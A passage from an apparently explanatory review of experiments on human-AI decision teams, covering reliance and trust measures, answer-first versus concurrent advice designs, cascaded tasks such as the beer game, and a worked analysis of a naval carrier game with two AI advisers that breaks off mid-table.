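# Experiments on human-AI teams making multi-step decisions under time pressure

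## What one-step experiments measure and what they leave out

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems working towards a shared result. In most experiments on such teams, an AI system, called an AI adviser, recommends an action and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. Researchers run these experiments to find out when people follow advice, whether they follow it when they should, and whether the team does better than the person or the AI system would alone. Most studies use one-step tasks, in which one decision has no effect on the next. A smaller number use tasks in which every decision changes the situation that follows, time to think is limited, and the result is known only at the end. Researchers took most of the concepts and measures for these studies from one-step experiments, along with some practices that are poorly suited to linked decisions.

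### Reliance, trust and mental models

Suppose a navigation app recommends a left turn at a junction, and the driver can turn left or carry on. *Reliance* is a behaviour, namely how far the driver's turns depend on the app's recommendations. *Trust* is an attitude, the driver's belief that the app will help, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. A driver may follow an app they have little trust in when they are in a strange city and have no better guide, or ignore one they trust highly on the way home.

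*Overreliance* means following wrong advice, such as a route into a closed road, and *underreliance* means rejecting right advice, such as a detour that would have saved twenty minutes. To avoid both, the driver needs a good *mental model*, a working idea of what the app does, what information it has and what it gets wrong. For example, the app may be excellent on motorways but have no data on roadworks in the villages. A driver who has noticed this can adjust their trust to the type of road instead of raising or lowering it everywhere.

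Data also show that reported trust can be a poor guide to reliance. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) gave 298 people a series of decisions with AI advice and then a trust questionnaire. Trust scores correlated only weakly with the rate of agreement with the AI (r = .25, r² ≈ .06), so differences in reported trust accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in agreement. A study that reports only a questionnaire therefore provides little evidence about what people did.

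### Two ways to run a trial

To find out whether advice changes a decision, experimenters can use an *answer-first* design, in which the person answers, sees the advice and answers again. The instructions in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describe a standard trial, in which participants read a personal finance scenario, choose one of four or five options, see the response of an AI financial adviser, then keep or change their choice. Many experimenters also ask for confidence both times. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants predicted something about a person from a profile and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice.

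The two answers show directly whether a person switched, meaning that their first answer differed from the advice and their final answer matched it. The switch rate is the share of disagreements that end this way. The agreement rate, the share of all final answers that match the advice, is easier to collect but harder to interpret. Experimenters can add further stages to separate the effects of different parts of the advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants solved puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Accuracy rose after the answer and then levelled off, but confidence rose only after the explanation. A single final answer would not have shown that the explanation made people more confident without making them more accurate.

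In the *concurrent* format, the person sees the problem and the AI's advice together and answers once. This is closer to how many people use AI systems at work, since few employers want staff to write down a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice. However, *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains that a single answer cannot show whether a person who agrees with the AI took its advice or reached the same answer alone.

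Their way round the problem is to estimate what the person would have answered without help. Participants classified noisy images into 16 categories, in alternating blocks with and without AI assistance. From the unassisted blocks a statistical model estimates θ, the probability that a given person gets a given image right alone. Let α be the probability that the person switches to the advice when it differs from their own answer. When the advice is right, the probability of a right final answer is then

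θ + (1 − θ)α.

If a person would be right 60% of the time alone and is right 80% of the time when shown correct advice, then α = 0.5, meaning they took the advice on half the occasions when they would otherwise have been wrong. The full model lets α vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's overall accuracy. As a check, Tejeda and colleagues ran a separate answer-first experiment and observed patterns of switching similar to those inferred with the model. The model assumes that people form their own answer before weighing the advice, so it doesn't fit someone who reads the advice and never forms an answer of their own.

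The terms used for one-step experiments can mislead anyone searching for studies of linked decisions. Tejeda and colleagues call the answer-first format the "sequential paradigm", and others call it "two-step" or "2-step", "multi-stage" or "judge-advisor". All of these terms describe the order of events within a single decision. But *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2026) uses "sequential" for tasks in which one decision leads to another. A task is one-step, whatever it is called, if the second answer concerns the same problem as the first.

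### Answering first changes what people do

An early direct comparison, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), suggested that answering before seeing the AI's advice affects the final decision. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight gave a provisional diagnosis first. Final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings in the concurrent group and 89% in the answer-first group. The gap was small because most findings were absent from most dogs, so radiologists in both groups nearly always agreed with the AI. When the AI flagged a finding as present, radiologists reported it in 71% of cases with concurrent advice and 65% when they had answered first.

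The radiologists who had answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and changed their answer on about 5% of the findings where they and the AI disagreed. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had also found less overreliance when people committed to an answer first. The plausible explanation that emerged for such results was that forming an opinion makes people think, and thinking protects them from bad advice.

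Spillner and colleagues found the opposite, that answering before seeing the AI's prediction increased overreliance. Their participants imagined working in a university's student support office and judged, from grades, family background and tuition debts, whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The experimenters fixed the AI's predictions in advance so that 11 were right and four wrong. Of the 298 participants, 152 saw the prediction immediately and 146 answered first. In a logistic model, the odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high for those who answered first (coefficient 0.46, p = .001). When their initial answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 35% of the time. Their accuracy before seeing the advice was 67%. Final accuracy across both groups was 73%, the same as the AI's.

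This result is tentative because every participant saw the same four wrong predictions, so peculiarities of those four students could matter a good deal, and because nobody's pay depended on the answers. However, Spillner and colleagues point out that low stakes should have favoured the other outcome, since a bored participant who has already answered can simply repeat the answer. Their participants instead became more open to the advice after working on the case.

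Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested a variant in which people answered first and saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted them. In the last of three experiments, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. Each person judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with concurrent advice and 40 in the conditional format. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs. Both kinds of advice improved accuracy compared with no advice, and the difference between them was not significant. Accuracy in the conditional format was 93.17%, slightly higher than the AI's alone.

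On the pairs that the AI got wrong, people did significantly better with concurrent advice than in the conditional format, where they answered first and saw advice only if their answer differed from the AI's prediction. Overreliance made up 2.12% of all decisions with concurrent advice and 0.9% in the conditional format. The 0.9% excludes another 1.92% of decisions in which the person's first answer already matched a wrong prediction, so no advice appeared and the mistake stood. Including them brings the conditional format's total to 2.82%, more than in the concurrent format.

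Part of the problem is an ambiguity that Tejeda and colleagues describe: someone who agrees with the AI might have given the same answer without it. The AI was wrong on 7.5% of pairs, and people with concurrent advice agreed with a wrong prediction about 28% of the time (2.12 divided by 7.5). People answering alone in the conditional format made the same mistake as the AI about 26% of the time. Most of what the study counts as overreliance on concurrent advice may therefore be human error that the AI happened to share. Subtracting one rate from the other would be too crude, since each person saw only three wrong predictions per condition, but the example shows that "overreliance" can measure different things in two columns of the same table.

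Across the three studies, people switched on 5%, 35% and 44% of disagreements. The lowest figure comes from professionals doing their own job and the others from online volunteers doing an unfamiliar one, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to any single cause. Asking for a first answer is itself a treatment, and it can also take longer. Spillner and colleagues' answer-first participants needed 16.4 minutes on average, against 13.8 for the rest, though Fogliato and colleagues found no such difference. A couple of extra minutes hardly matter in an untimed survey, but requiring two answers at every step changes a task that has a tight time limit.

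### Learning where an adviser errs

Neither format reveals much about *why* a person accepts one recommendation and rejects another. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put the mental model at the centre of that question, and their design still serves as a clear picture of what a one-step experiment is. They describe the team's work as a cycle, repeated for each time *t*:

1. The environment provides an input, *x*ₜ.
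2. The AI recommends an action, *h*(*x*ₜ), possibly a mistaken one.
3. The person makes a decision, *u*ₜ.
4. The environment returns a reward, *r*ₜ, which depends on the decision, on the best action (hidden from the person) and on other costs such as time.

The team's performance is the sum of the rewards. Bansal and colleagues define the AI's *error boundary* as a function that assigns "true" to an input if the AI's recommendation is correct and "false" otherwise. The simplest mental model is the person's version of that function, built from the features of the input the person can see. Where the two functions differ, the person will accept wrong advice or reject correct advice.

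To study how people learn an error boundary, the experimenters had to stop them from learning the task itself. They built a game in which objects of various shapes, colours and sizes pass along an assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommends a label, defective or not defective. The player can accept the label or press a "compute" button, which always gives the correct one. The game assigns the true labels at random, so practice doesn't help players spot defective objects. They can learn only when Marvin errs, for instance on every small circle.

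| | Marvin right | Marvin wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +$0.04 | −$0.16 |
| Compute | 0 | 0 |

These payoffs fix how reliable advice must be before it is worth taking. If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting earns on average 0.04*p* − 0.16(1 − *p*) dollars. Computing earns nothing, so accepting pays only when

0.04*p* > 0.16(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 0.16/0.20 = 0.80.

The threshold depends on what computing earns as well as on the penalty. If computing earned one cent, Marvin would have to be right more than 85% of the time. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a companion paper by the same group, set Marvin's starting accuracy at exactly 80%. At that accuracy, a player who always accepts expects to earn nothing, the same as a player who always computes. A player who knows the error boundary accepts the 80 right recommendations in every 100, computes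 the rest, and earns $3.20. Any earnings above zero come from telling good advice from bad, or from luck, so the score is a fairly clean measure of the player's mental model of Marvin.

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 online workers for each condition. The workers did learn, and on average the gap between their earnings and the best possible earnings shrank over the rounds. Learning could be uneven, as one worker's record shows. Marvin, the AI, erred on all small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles, but lost money several times on small blue ones before learning to override those too. The worker acted as if colour were irrelevant only after another mistake.

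Teams scored higher when the boundary of Marvin's errors took one rule to describe ("red and square") than when it took two ("red and square, or small and circle"), and scores generally fell as the number of visible features grew. Workers also did better when the errors were consistent. When Marvin erred only on objects that fitted the rule, though not on all of them, the share of workers making the best choice still rose over time. When Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on 15% of those that did not, the share stayed close to half. Teams can therefore perform quite differently with two equally accurate advisers.

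The payoffs weaken the last of those conditions. On objects outside the rule, Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when the errors were all on one side. A cautious worker therefore lost very little by computing everything, and some of the apparent failure to learn may have been a reasonable lack of interest. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which in a study of learning will discard some honest people who did not learn.

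The companion paper supplies stronger evidence that the mental model matters, because the experimenters changed the AI partway through the game. After 75 of 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, the new errors were a subset of the old ones (for example, small blue squares instead of all blue squares), and the team's performance improved. For another group, Marvin began to err on objects where players had learned to accept its advice, and those teams did worse than teams whose Marvin had never improved. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) reports that comparisons of how different patterns of error affect a team are still scarce.

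### What the cycle lacks

In Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game, the next object arrives regardless of what the player did with the last one. A wrong acceptance costs 16 cents and has no other effect on the game. The player remembers and learns from earlier rounds, but the *state*, meaning everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, does not depend on earlier decisions, so the experimenter can mark each recommendation right or wrong by itself. In contrast, when the driver with the navigation app accepts a detour, the driver faces junctions that would never have come up on the main road. A detour that is excellent if followed to the end may leave the driver worse off if abandoned halfway, so the quality of the advice depends partly on what the person does afterwards.

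The four-stage cycle also gives results immediately, so a player who loses 16 cents knows which acceptance caused the loss. Many one-step experiments, including those by Spillner and colleagues and Kokje and colleagues, give no result after each trial, but each answer still has its own correct value. A driver who arrives forty minutes late after a dozen turns has only one result from which to judge them all. Working out which earlier decision, or which adviser, caused a later result is called *credit assignment*, and without it a person can hardly learn an error boundary. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, observe that earlier work has focused on single-step decisions with immediate outcomes.

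The cycle's reward can include a penalty for time, but the payoffs in the assembly-line game do not, so players can look at a blue square for as long as they like. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that participants in the existing literature mostly work without time pressure. People are under time pressure when a limit or penalty leaves them less time than they would choose to take, so setting a time limit is not enough to create it. Spillner and colleagues' participants had an hour, but they took a quarter of that on average, and only two of 300 ran out of time.

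In a *cascaded task*, each decision changes the situation and the options at later steps. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to final result. The effects of a single piece of advice can last until the episode ends.

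## Choosing a task in which decisions are linked

To study how one piece of advice affects the rest of an episode, a researcher needs a task in which one decision affects the next. Titles and abstracts don't reliably show which tasks do this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of reliance, uses "multi-step" for the answer-first format, which 20 of the studies used. Elsewhere, "multi-step" and "sequential" can refer to any of four kinds of task, not all of which have linked decisions.

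### Four kinds of task

*Independent trials* are one-step tasks in a row, as in the assembly-line game by Bansal and colleagues.

A *split problem* is a single question broken into parts. For example, a person might verify a claim about a treaty by checking three separate facts and combining the answers. A mistake about one fact can make the final answer wrong, but it does not change the other two facts.

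In a *cascaded task*, a mistake changes what the person faces next. In Parakh and Feigh's naval game, for example, a player who launches all five aircraft at the start has none left for later.

In *continuous joint action*, the person and the AI system act at the same time in a shared setting. The usual example is Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes. The AI system controls one cook and does not advise the person controlling the other.

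| | Independent trials | Split problem | Cascaded task | Continuous joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linkage | None, apart from what the person learns | The parts combine into one answer | Each decision changes the next state | Each partner's actions change the state for both |
| Usual feedback | After each trial, or none | On the final answer, or none | At the end of the episode, sometimes with a running score | Visible effects and a shared score during play |
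| Usual clock | None | None | Varies, often a limit on each decision | The game moves on whether or not the person acts |
| AI's role | Recommends an answer | Recommends a final answer, sometimes with answers to the parts | Recommends an action | Acts as a partner |

Experimenters can add a clock to any of these tasks, so a timed task isn't necessarily a cascaded one.

In some studies, it is hard to say whether the decisions are linked. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, had participants reveal facts about two options one at a time, decide when to stop, and then choose an option. An AI assistant summarised participants' notes on request. Each click changed what a participant knew but did not change the options themselves, and someone who had clicked on an unhelpful fact could click again. This design suits studies of how AI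 help affects a search for information, but it reveals little about how people cope with a bad decision, because only the final choice has consequences.

### The cascaded task defined

Straitouri and colleagues give a formal model of linked decisions, which in simplified form has four parts. At step *t*:

1. The situation is in state *s*ₜ.
2. The person takes an action, *a*ₜ, with or without advice.
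3. The situation moves to a new state, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *u*ₜ), where *u*ₜ stands for chance.
4. The person receives a reward, *r*ₜ, which depends on the old state, the action and the new state.

The result of an episode is the sum of the rewards *r*ₜ from step *t* = 1 to the last step, *T*. Straitouri and colleagues also multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one, so a point earned late is worth a little less than one earned early. In many games, most of the rewards are zero and the score comes at the end.

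A task is cascaded only if *a*ₜ influences *s*ₜ₊₁ through the function *f*. Otherwise, it is a series of independent trials, even if the rewards add up to a single score.

A small example shows why this matters for judging advice. A courier has three hours to deliver parcels from a badly loaded van. Each hour, the courier can either deliver four parcels or spend the hour sorting the van and deliver none. Once the van is sorted, the courier can deliver seven parcels an hour.

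| Plan | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never sort | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Sort in hour 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 | **14** |
| Sort in hour 2 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| Sort in hour 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Sorting the van is the best first move, even though no parcels are delivered in the first hour and four would be delivered under the alternative. An experimenter who scored each hour separately would mark the advice to sort the van as a mistake.

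Listing every total is easy with four plans, but longer tasks have far too many plans, so the usual method is to work backwards from the end. In the last hour, an unsorted van is worth 4 parcels and a sorted one 7. With two hours left and an unsorted van, delivering is worth 4 now plus 4 later, and sorting is worth 0 now plus 7 later, so the courier should deliver. With three hours left and an unsorted van, delivering is worth 4 now plus 8 later, and sorting is worth 0 now plus 14 later, so the courier should sort first. The *value* of an action is its immediate reward plus the best total obtainable from the state it leads to, and advice is right when it recommends the action with the highest value.

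The same advice is therefore right at nine o'clock but wrong at ten. Like the driver's detour, it can also backfire if the person abandons it halfway. Someone who sorts the van in the first hour and then goes back to the old route, at four parcels an hour, delivers only 8. An experimenter has to decide whether to judge advice by the best decisions that could follow it or by the ones the person is likely to make.

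### Do errors compound?

A common argument for studying linked decisions is that small errors compound. A person who chooses correctly 90% of the time has only about a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of making seven correct choices in a row.

That figure is correct, but it describes the chance of a perfect episode, and most tasks don't require perfection. Suppose that a person who is on course has a 10% chance of going off course at each step, and that a person who is off course has a 50% chance of getting back. If *p* is the probability of being on course now, the probability at the next step is

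0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*).

Starting on course and repeating this seven times gives about 83%. The error rate is the same, but the person can now recover from errors. Many real tasks allow this. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, points out that a manager who keeps adjusting stock towards a target will eventually correct an adjustment that was too small or too large.

Both calculations assume that the chance of a new error stays the same throughout. But it may rise after a mistake if the mistake puts the person in a situation that they, or the AI adviser, have rarely met. Researchers should therefore measure how often people recover from mistakes in the chosen task before making claims about compounding.

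### Fact-checking in steps

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study of a split problem. Its 233 participants used passages from Wikipedia to judge whether ten claims were true. The AI adviser used one language model to divide each claim into three smaller facts and another to check each fact, then combined the results into a verdict. The researchers chose the claims so that the verdict was right on seven and wrong on three.

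All four groups used the answer-first format. One group judged the whole claim and saw only the AI's verdict. A second group did the same but also saw the AI's three facts and its answer to each. A third group judged the three facts themselves before seeing the same information as the second. The fourth group did the same as the third and also rated how useful each passage was, which He and colleagues hoped would make them read more carefully.

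Final accuracy averaged 66% across the groups, against 70% for the AI alone. Averaging the published results claim by claim shows where the differences arose:

| Group | All ten claims | AI right (7 claims) | AI wrong (3 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, verdict only | 71% | 86% | 34% |
| Whole claim, verdict and AI's steps | 67% | 86% | 24% |
| Step by step | 66% | 80% | 34% |
| Step by step, rating passages | 62% | 74% | 32% |

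He and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step workflow can help when advice is misleading. It did help compared with showing people the AI's steps without having them work through them; people in that group were the most easily misled. But it had no clear advantage over showing people only the verdict. The step-by-step group did much better than the verdict-only group on a misleading claim about a moth (26% against 9%), but much worse on one about a hotel company (about 15% against 33%). With only three claims, the peculiarities of each one matter too much to attribute these differences to the workflow.

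The loss of accuracy on the other seven claims is clearer, and one of them suggests a reason for it. The claim that a Wampanoag chief had served in a particular naval force was true, and the AI's verdict was correct, but the passages didn't contain enough to confirm one of the three facts. Accuracy was 80% among people who saw only the verdict and 50% in the step-by-step group. On a false claim with a similar gap in its evidence, the two groups were about equally accurate. People who worked through the steps may have rejected the whole claim when they couldn't confirm one fact, which lowers accuracy only when the claim is true.

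He and colleagues also split the participants who worked in steps by how accurately they judged the smaller facts. The more accurate half got 70% of the final answers right, and the other half got 58%. They take this as evidence that the workflow succeeds when people consider the steps properly. But the experiment did not assign participants to these halves, and people who are good at checking small facts are probably good at checking large ones too.

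The study also shows that when a problem is split, errors on the parts can be only loosely connected to errors in the final answer. Participants judged about 73% of the smaller facts correctly. If their errors were independent, they would have judged all three facts correctly for only 39% of claims, yet their final accuracy was well over 60%. One false part makes a claim false, so a person can misjudge another part and still reach the right verdict, and everyone had the AI's answer to fall back on. He and colleagues say that their sub-tasks were largely independent. The results can help anyone decide whether to show an AI system's intermediate steps, but the study didn't test what happens when following bad advice creates a new and harder problem.

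### When the AI acts instead of advising

Decisions in the cooking game Overcooked are strongly linked. If one cook blocks a corridor, the other has to wait or find another way round. In the formal description of the game in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the next state depends on the current state and both players' actions, and the players share one reward. The paper counts over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study how AI systems cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

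The main difficulty in this research is that AI systems trained by playing with copies of themselves develop their own habits. Zhang and colleagues examined a group of such systems when each was standing just below a cooking pot, holding an onion. Some tended to walk left and others to use the pot. Either habit can work with a partner who expects it, but a new partner doesn't know which to expect.

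Zhang and colleagues trained a system with many partners in many kitchens, then asked 73 people to play with it and with five other systems, in random order, for 200 of the game's time steps each. Teams earned the most with the new system, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a faster-paced version of the game, with timers on orders and bonuses for fast delivery. Its AI cook predicts what several types of partner would do next, compares those predictions with what the person does, and adjusts its play to the type that fits best.

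These experiments measure coordination under time pressure well, but the AI cook makes no recommendations for the person to accept or reject. A high score doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI cook or worked around it. A researcher might infer reliance from behaviour, such as whether the person leaves the plates for the AI cook to collect, but would then need to know what the person would have done with a different partner. This is a harder version of the problem that Tejeda and colleagues faced with concurrent advice.

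The difference also limits what an advice study can borrow from this literature. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers into five types of team, according to features such as how the members depend on one another and who leads. They doubt that findings transfer between the types, even though the papers use the same name for all of them. (In their scheme "sequential" has yet another meaning, namely that one member must act before another can.)

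### Microworlds and the beer game

Researchers studied linked decisions, under the name *dynamic decision making*, long before AI advisers existed. They used computer simulations called *microworlds*, which are simple enough for a laboratory but respond to what the player does. Dörner and Güss, for example, observed players running a chocolate company, guiding a tribe of semi-nomads in the Sahel and fighting wildfires.

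Brehmer and Nählinder's *Achieving what cannot be done* repeats an influential 1991 definition of a dynamic task. Such a task requires a series of decisions, the decisions depend on one another, the situation changes both by itself and in response to the person, and the person must decide in real time. A cascaded task requires only that the decisions depend on one another, so a chess problem without a clock would be cascaded but not dynamic in this sense.

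Their own microworld, NEWFIRE, puts a player in charge of eight firefighting units on a map of 324 squares. Fire spreads while the units travel, so a player who sends just enough units for the fire on the screen will have too few when they arrive. In earlier experiments with NEWFIRE, people quickly learned to cope with this kind of delay by responding fast and with many units. They had much more trouble when units waited before carrying out an order, or when reports arrived late. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest this is because players can see a unit travelling but have to infer the other delays.

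They then tested how well people had learned the travel delay. Ten students fought 28 fires, some of which needed one unit and others four. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to the small fires and 4.2 to the large ones, so they distinguished only roughly between the two. They also avoided the problem of the delay by moving nearly all their units out across the map in the 40 seconds before each fire started, so that some would be close wherever it began. In a second experiment, players who couldn't move units in advance did not distinguish between the two kinds of fire at all. People can therefore perform well in a task without learning what the experimenter built it to study. An experimenter could easily mistake this sort of preparation for good use of advice unless the software also records what players do between decisions.

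The *beer game* is the best-known experiment on delays. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship beer to the customer below them in the chain and order more from the supplier above. Orders take several weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week and an unfilled order costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week until week five, when they start buying eight a week for the rest of the game.

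This single change caused retailers to run low and order extra, then order extra again because nothing had arrived yet. The disturbance spread to the factories, whose orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average. The late deliveries then arrived together and left everyone with far too much stock. In the games that Sterman analysed, teams' costs averaged ten times the benchmark.

Sterman fitted a simple ordering rule to each player's decisions and found that players took account of only about a third of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. He compares this to a diner who, still hungry, orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first hasn't come. Most players also blamed the swings on outside events, although customer demand had changed only once and their own orders had caused the rest. Players with an AI adviser could blame the adviser as well.

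The players in Sterman's game didn't know what customers would buy, so some of the over-ordering might have been a sensible precaution. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, ruled out that explanation by telling every player how likely each level of demand was. Orders still swung more widely the further a player was from the customer.

Researchers disagree more about whether people can learn to do better. In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, Fu and Gonzalez had 20 people play 20 games each, and the average cost fell from 372 in the first game to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the last. In recordings of them thinking aloud, players increasingly mentioned beer on order and planned for changes in demand. In a second experiment, hiding information that players didn't need cut the cost of the first game to 218.

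Fu and Gonzalez present this as evidence against the view that people can't learn to control systems with delays. However, their game was easier than Sterman's. A computer played the other three roles and passed demand along without exaggerating it, so each person had to manage only their own mistakes. The improvement is still large enough that researchers who run a single episode per person may mistake unfamiliarity with the task for a response to advice.

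### Checks before settling on a task

Before recruiting anyone, a researcher can test whether early choices matter by having a computer player make two different opening moves and then play both episodes to the end in the same way. If the final scores hardly differ, the task is close to a series of independent trials, even if it has an elaborate story. A task can also have the opposite fault, where the opening decides the result and later advice makes no difference.

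Novices also need to learn the rules in minutes. Brehmer and Nählinder allowed about 20 minutes of practice in a 90-minute session. Fu and Gonzalez made people repeat a short training game until they kept their costs below a set level, which took 3.4 attempts on average. Training to a standard like this is better than a fixed practice period because fewer people are still confused when the experiment starts. It doesn't make them good players, as the next 20 beer games showed, so researchers should report results episode by episode.

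The experimenter also has to know what good play looks like to judge whether a piece of advice is right or wrong. For the courier task, this can be worked out by hand in a minute. The beer game was too complex for Sterman to calculate the best possible play, so he used simulation to find the best settings for his ordering rule and took the resulting cost as his benchmark. This was enough to show that people did badly, since the best possible play could not cost more than the benchmark. It would be weaker support for marking individual orders as mistakes, because an order that departs from the rule might be better than the one the rule gives.

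Finally, the person must be able to contribute something. If the AI adviser plays better than people in every state, the best strategy is to accept all its advice, and the experiment measures only how readily people do so. People can still contribute when the AI is much better on average. In a wildfire game with 1,600 participants, Straitouri and colleagues found that their AI system did far better than people playing alone, but people who chose from a shortlist of actions that the system had selected outperformed it by over 2%.

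An experimenter who can calculate the best action can still leave room for a human contribution by giving the adviser less information than the experimenter has. With the same information, the adviser could be programmed to recommend the best action every time. In the formal model by Straitouri and colleagues, the person sees the full state and the AI system may receive an incomplete version of it. Suppose the courier knows that most of the parcels are going to one tower block, so sorting the van would raise the rate only to five an hour. Software whose estimate is seven an hour will still recommend sorting first. That plan would deliver 10 parcels, compared with 12 for never sorting, so the courier has a good reason to overrule the software.

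## A worked case: the carrier game with two AI advisers

In the carrier game, as in the courier's task, the person has information that the software lacks. The player commands a small naval force with two AI advisers, one for defence and one for offence, and each adviser has information about only its own part of the battle. *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*, by Parakh, Bowers and Feigh, set out the design at Georgia Tech in 2025. Parakh and Feigh reported the first results in 2026 and concluded that players who lost often corrected the wrong part of their play. The study shows how hard it is to infer players' learning from a game that combines linked decisions, time pressure and a result that comes only at the end.

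### How a game runs

Each side has an aircraft carrier in the middle of its region. The player has five aircraft to divide between defending their carrier and attacking the enemy's. Enemy aircraft can enter the player's region at any time. The final score is the health of the player's carrier minus the health of the enemy's.

The player makes up to seven decisions in a game, a minute apart, about how many aircraft to send to each region. Each adviser posts a recommended number in a chat box, and the player has 30 seconds to type in a decision while the battle continues. The software flies the aircraft and picks their targets, so the player decides only how many go where, and when.

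Each adviser is a neural network that learned by trial and error. During training, a second network with information about the whole battle graded the adviser's choices, but the adviser itself receives information only about its own region, not the other adviser's.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how one decision can limit the next. Suppose a player has five aircraft available and two enemy aircraft enter the player's region. The defence adviser recommends sending three aircraft and the offence adviser recommends sending two. If the player accepts both recommendations, all five aircraft take off. A minute later, two more enemy aircraft arrive and the defence adviser recommends sending two. The player cannot follow this advice, even if it is excellent, because no aircraft are left.

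A more cautious player might have sent one aircraft to defend at the first decision and kept four. Their carrier may have taken more damage by the second decision, but they can still respond to the new arrivals, attack, or wait again. The two players may also get different advice from then on, because their game states differ. Whether the first recommendation of three aircraft was a mistake depends partly on what the offence adviser recommended at the same time.

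### Players and conditions

Parakh and Feigh recruited 30 people and analysed the games of 26. Each person played two practice games and then six test games. Some players saw a confidence score between 50% and 100% beside each recommendation, and the others saw only the recommendation. Parakh and colleagues calculated the scores from the probabilities the networks assigned to their own choices. They picked scenarios in which confident advice led to better outcomes than unconfident advice.

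The test games differed in difficulty, and players faced the levels in one of two orders. Some advisers had finished training and gave fairly good advice, while others came from an earlier stage of training and gave worse advice.

At the end of a game, the screen showed the score, with negative scores shown as 0. Players therefore saw the same number whether they lost narrowly or badly, although anyone watching the battle would usually have noticed a bad loss.

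### Turning moves into strategies

Parakh and Feigh reduced each game to one of six strategies, because a full record of every deployment to both regions is too detailed to compare directly across 26 people. They first looked at how the player divided the aircraft and, if the division was balanced, at how the player responded when enemy aircraft arrived.

| Strategy | How the player used the aircraft |
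|---|---|
| S-0, risk-seeking | Mostly for attack |
| S-1, balanced | Waited after the enemy arrived, then sent defenders a few at a time |
| S-2, balanced | Waited and sent defenders together, or responded at once but a few at a time |
| S-3, balanced | Responded at once with several defenders together |
| S-4, loss-averse | Mostly for defence |
| S-5, erratic | Sent defenders when there was no enemy to fight |

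For balanced games, they also recorded whether the player attacked early or late.

On this scheme, the defence adviser played S-3 and the offence adviser attacked early. The best scores came with S-1, in which defenders left late and gradually. The timing of the attack had a smaller effect, according to Parakh and Feigh. People therefore had something to contribute, since a player could do better by overruling the defence adviser about when defenders should leave. The coding makes the games comparable but discards much detail. For instance, a player who defended well for five minutes and then panicked gets one label for the whole game.

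### What changed after a bad result

Parakh and Feigh compared each game with the same player's next one. They called a game good if the screen showed a score of at least 1 and bad if it showed 0. They then used Poisson regression, a standard method for count data, to analyse the moves between strategies.

They report that after bad games, players made three times as many switches from the risk-seeking strategy as from the loss-averse one (coefficient 1.10, p = .045). Players also switched more often from S-3 (1.36, p = .011). After good games, the difference for risk-seeking players was significantly smaller (interaction −1.79, p = .016), but the reduction for S-3 was not significant (p = .082). Overall, the effect of the result depended on the strategy the player started from (χ²(3) = 11.85, p = .008).

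The second finding is that many players kept the same defence strategy after a loss but attacked later in the next game, while players who had won tended to keep their timing. The statistical model again showed an interaction between timing and result (χ²(1) = 9.18, p = .002), which held when Parakh and Feigh added players who had changed their defence within the balanced strategies (χ²(1) = 8.01, p = .005).

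However, these models don't seem to measure switching. The published coefficients and standard errors are enough to calculate how many games each estimate is based on. The numbers below are for players who stayed within the balanced strategies.

| | Bad result | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked early | 16 | 8 |
| Attacked late | 6 | 17 |

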